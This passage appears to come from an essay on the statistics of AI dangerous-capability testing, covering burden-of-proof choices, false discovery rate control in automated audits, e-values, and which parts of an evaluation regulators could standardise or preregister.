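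Reversing the burden of proof avoids this. Suppose the developer may call a model safe only if every one of the 50 tests rules out danger at the 5% level. A model that is dangerous in one area will pass the test for that danger at most 5% of the time, so no correction is necessary. The drawback is that harmless models will often fail. With 50 attempts per test, a model with a 1% success rate on every task would pass all 50 tests only about 1% of the time. With 200 attempts per test, it would almost always pass, so the developer can solve the problem by testing more.

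In a wide search for unknown problems, an auditor who checks thousands of behaviours can tolerate some false leads as long as most are real, so she can instead limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of her reported findings that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) does this for audits in which an AI model proposes tests of another model in successive rounds. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values for similar audits, because ordinary p-values place rigid constraints on how the data arise.

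### What to standardise

Most of the practical objections concern secrecy and choices made late, and a regulator can address those without requiring the same test for every risk. She could standardise the items in the left-hand column below across all risks and let those in the right-hand column vary with the problem.

| Standard for every evaluation | Free to vary, if chosen beforehand |
|---|---|
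| Raw counts for each task, including abandoned runs | Which statistic summarises them |
| A stated cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | The error rates that follow from it |
| A preregistered plan, including when testing will stop | A fixed number of attempts or continuous monitoring |
| A reason for the choice of method | Fisher's test, a Neyman-Pearson rule, a posterior or an e-value |
| Any prior, published with at least one alternative | How much weight earlier models get |

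Preregistration should restrict a developer's claims about safety more tightly than its reports of danger. If a tester departs from the plan and sees the model break into a well-defended network, the developer can't dismiss the result because the test was unplanned. But if she finds an unplanned version of the test in which the model fails to break in, the developer shouldn't count that as evidence of safety until she has repeated it under a plan fixed in advance.
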